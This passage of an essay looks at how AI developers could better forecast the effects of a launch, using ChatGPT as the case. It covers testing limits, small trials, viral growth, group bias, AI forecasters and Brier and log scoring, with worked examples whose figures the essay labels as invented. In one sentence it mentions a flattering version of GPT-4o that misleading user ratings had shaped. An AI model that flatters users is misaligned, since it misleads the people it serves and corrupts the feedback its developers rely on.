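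They still answer only part of the question. A rough breakdown is

P(harm) = P(the model can do it) × P(someone tries) × P(it works on real victims)

To use invented figures, a developer might start with estimates of 50%, 10% and 50%, which multiply to 2.5%. If an experiment then raises the first estimate to 95%, the total rises only to about 4.8%, because the experiment provided no evidence about whether anybody would try. OpenAI acknowledged this limit in its report on GPT-4, saying that the weapons testers had not set out to assess how likely anyone was to use the model for that purpose.

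An experimenter can also test the wrong thing. Someone testing in 2019 whether GPT-2 would help people impersonate others would probably have checked whether it could copy a particular person's style. But the scammers OpenAI caught years later mostly wanted its models to translate text and make it sound like a lawyer had written it.

The choice of testers matters for the same reason. OpenAI admitted that its GPT-4 testers were mostly highly educated people with ties to English-speaking countries, and that the way it found them probably favoured risks already familiar to academics and AI companies. Relying on such testers is a milder version of asking what an evil OpenAI would do. OpenAI might have learned more from a former fraud investigator in Phnom Penh than from another machine-learning researcher.

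### What a trial with 50 people can measure

Small trials measure how people who already have a product use it. About five of the 50 people in ChatGPT's trial used it daily. If those 50 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 3% to 22%. Even that wide range would have been good enough for planning if OpenAI had known how many people would try the product.

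The number who would try it depended on how fast it spread from person to person. Let r be the average number of new users that each user brings in. Starting with 50 people, the number who join in the twentieth round is

50 × r²⁰

If a round takes three days, 20 rounds take two months. The results for three values of r are

| New users per user (r) | People joining in round 20 |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | About 1,900 |
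| 1.5 | About 166,000 |
| 1.8 | About 6.4 million |

OpenAI couldn't have measured r, because it had picked every tester itself. Suppose it had let them invite anyone they liked, and they had brought in an average of 1.5 people each. With only 50 testers, the margin of error would have been about 0.3 either way, even if everyone were about equally inclined to share, so the result would have been consistent with everything in the table. The true uncertainty would have been larger, because people vary more than that in how much they share, and r falls as a product runs out of new people.

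That wide range would still have been useful, because a team that had seen it could not have treated 100,000 users as the maximum.

One of the reasons people liked ChatGPT also didn't show up in a private trial. The testers' main difficulty was not knowing what to talk to it about, and this made the trial look discouraging. The public release solved that problem because people could copy conversations they saw in other people's screenshots.

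A remark Altman made to investors in January 2023 suggests another way to improve forecasts. Kahn reported that Altman called such systems "impressive but not robust". They amaze people in a first demonstration, he said, but their weaknesses show after a hundred uses. A trial should therefore record first impressions separately from opinions after a few weeks, since first impressions are more useful for forecasting how many people will try a product, and later opinions for forecasting how many will keep using it.

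### Watching real use

Developers who study what people do after a launch don't have to guess who will use the product. Such study has also corrected some of OpenAI's mistaken beliefs, such as the idea that limiting the length of GPT-3's output would prevent much misuse. But the findings come too late to guide the release being studied. *How People Use ChatGPT* covered messages up to July 2025, more than two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, when schools and rivals had already adjusted to the product.

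Such studies are more useful for forecasting the next release if it resembles the last one. Epoch AI thinks its forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer, and it recommends collecting more. This fits the tournament result that extending a trend beats most individual judgment, because forecasters can only extend a trend that someone has measured. In 2022 OpenAI had years of data on programmers using its API but none on people using a free chatbot, so it had no obvious trend to extend.

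The kind of data a company collects matters as much as how early it collects it. OpenAI had plenty of data from real users before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, but the thumbs-up ratings were misleading. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI had promised more varied evidence, including surveys of users and firms and experiments on how the model changes people's performance at work.

A company is also unlikely to notice every effect on people who aren't its customers, such as teachers. Clark thinks governments should do some of the monitoring. OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement had called on them to track AI's effects on society and how widely it was spreading, and five years later he still agreed with that recommendation, though he had lost confidence in much of the rest of the announcement. He argues that monitoring would be useful whatever happens, whereas a policy designed for one predicted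 future is wasted, or harmful, if the prediction is wrong.

### Would outsiders have done better?

The usual argument for asking several people is that their errors cancel. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. OpenAI staff's betting pool and office poll provided something like a group forecast for ChatGPT, but it was still far too low.

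Averaging only removes errors that differ from person to person. If people share an average error b, and their individual guesses scatter around it with standard deviation σ, then the expected squared error of the average of n independent guesses is

b² + σ²/n

If staff guesses were too low by 1.5 powers of ten on average (a factor of about 30), with a scatter of 0.5, one person's expected squared error would be 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. Averaging a hundred people's guesses would only reduce it to 2.2525, because averaging shrinks the scatter but not the error they share. That shared error is likely to be large among colleagues who have all used the same model for a year and remember the same failed chatbots.

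Outsiders would have helped if their bias (b) had been smaller, but it might not have been, because they had seen the same chatbots fail. Their advantage is that the model is still new to them and they have no stake in the launch. Even forecasters with a very good general record can be biased on particular subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms, which found that forecasts generally matched how often things happened but were systematically biased on some highly consequential subjects.

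Outside forecasts used to be slow and expensive, and a company had to trust strangers with its plans. AI is removing these obstacles. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test. In a contest described in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance. The gap had been 20 points a year earlier. A developer can now get a competent forecast in minutes, and could run the forecasting model on its own computers so that no details leak.

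It is unclear whether such forecasts would be useful for a product launch. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026), who had talked to people at the institute, put conditional questions first among the remaining challenges. Nearly every question a developer needs to ask before a launch is conditional, such as "What happens if we release this in March?"

### Writing the forecast down

Every method so far works better if the developer writes down its expectations as numbers before the launch and scores them afterwards. Because Todd had recorded his forecasts, he could see that he had repeatedly placed them halfway between an old, slower trend and a newer, faster one. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as smaller than one from 10% to 20%, although both are doublings on the relevant scale. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later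 forecasts were more accurate. This is one person's account of his own forecasting. OpenAI's staff couldn't do the same for ChatGPT, because most of the surviving evidence of what they expected is memories.

The usual way to score a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score. For each prediction, take the probability p, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. Then average over all the predictions:

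Brier score = average of (p − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Here is what OpenAI might have published on 29 November 2022, the day before it launched ChatGPT. The probabilities are invented, but the outcomes are real.

| Prediction | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a million people use it in the first week | 5% | Yes | (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 |
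| A large US school district bans it within six months | 10% | Yes | (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 |
| Google releases a competing chatbot within six months | 40% | Yes | (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36 |
| OpenAI withdraws it within a month | 15% | No | (0.15 − 0)² = 0.0225 |

The errors add up to 2.095, which divided by four gives a Brier score of about 0.52, much worse than answering 50% every time. Yet the probabilities are fairly sensible, and anyone who wrote them down would at least have been thinking about schools and Google. A single launch is not enough to judge a forecaster, particularly one that became famous for surprising people.

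The scores become more meaningful over many launches, but slowly. Suppose one launch in 20 attracts a million users in its first week. A forecaster who always says 5% will average a Brier score of 0.0475. One who always says 1%, a fifth of the true rate, will average 0.0491. It would take a very long series of launches to tell them apart.

A logarithmic score separates the two forecasters faster. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so lower is again better. When the million users arrive, the first forecaster scores about 3.0 and the second about 4.6. Their long-run averages are about 0.20 and 0.24, a difference of roughly a fifth instead of 3%. The logarithmic score is probably the better measure for launches, where the rare big success matters most.

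Companies can object that their forecasts contain commercial secrets. To protect them, a developer could publish a cryptographic hash of its forecasts on launch day and the forecasts themselves a year later. Anthropic has already used this kind of hashing for the software flaws it found with Claude Mythos Preview. If a developer revealed only the forecasts that turned out well, outsiders could count the hashes whose forecasts it never published.
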